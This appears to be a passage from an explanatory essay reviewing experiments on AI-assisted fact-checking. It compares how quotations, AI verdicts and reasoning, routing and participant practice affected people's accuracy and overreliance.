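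The improvement from quotations is promising but uncertain. Across nine comparisons with the unaided group, one p-value of 0.023 could easily arise by chance. The quotations were also not significantly better than most of the other displays. When the researchers offered new groups extra pay for accuracy, people with quotations scored 72.4% and unaided people 68.9%, which was not a significant difference (p = 0.35). The harm from verdicts and reasoning is better established, because it was large and appeared again in the groups offered extra pay. In the mazes, by contrast, a larger bonus had reduced overreliance.

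This experiment supports Fok and Weld's emphasis on checking. The quotations came word for word from web pages, so people could rely on the wording and judge whether it supported the sentence. But people took longer over each sentence with every form of assistance than they did alone, and quotations added more time than most. The quotations may have improved accuracy by giving people better material to think about, without saving effort.

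The quotations were also not an explanation in the usual sense, because people saw them without a recommendation or the AI's reasoning from its evidence to a verdict. The AI found sources and left the conclusion to the reader. Its success is therefore weak support for the original hope that people would make better decisions if they could see a model's reasons. On these uncertain sentences, people did better when they did not see those reasons.

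### When people get better at the task

Jain and colleagues report 91.3% accuracy for routing combined with quotations and 89.3% for routing with unaided people, but the two figures come from different waves of participants. If people decided the same 280 sentences in both waves, their majority vote must have risen from 71.3% to about 85% correct, a much larger gain than the six points from quotations in the controlled comparison. The researchers opened the later experiment to all previous participants and acknowledge that practice may have contributed to the high score.

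Individuals working without help scored higher in the third wave, probably partly because of practice. The wave was again open to earlier participants, some of whom had also done fact-checking for other research teams. Individuals scored 82.7% on all the sentences, up from 75.1% in the first wave, and 74.1% on the 280 uncertain ones, up from 67.3% in the second. The researchers did not follow the same individuals from wave to wave, so a change in who took part may account for some of the improvement.

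For these more skilled participants, quotations no longer made a significant difference. Overall accuracy after routing and majority votes was 90.3% without assistance and 90.5% with quotations. The full display, with reasoning, verdicts and confidence scores, now significantly lowered individual accuracy on the uncertain sentences, from 74.1% to 70.0% (p = 0.004).

This may be because unaided people's lead over the AI on these sentences had grown from 6.8 points in the second wave to 13.6 in the third. By the switching formula, the same amount of deference would then lower accuracy by twice as much.
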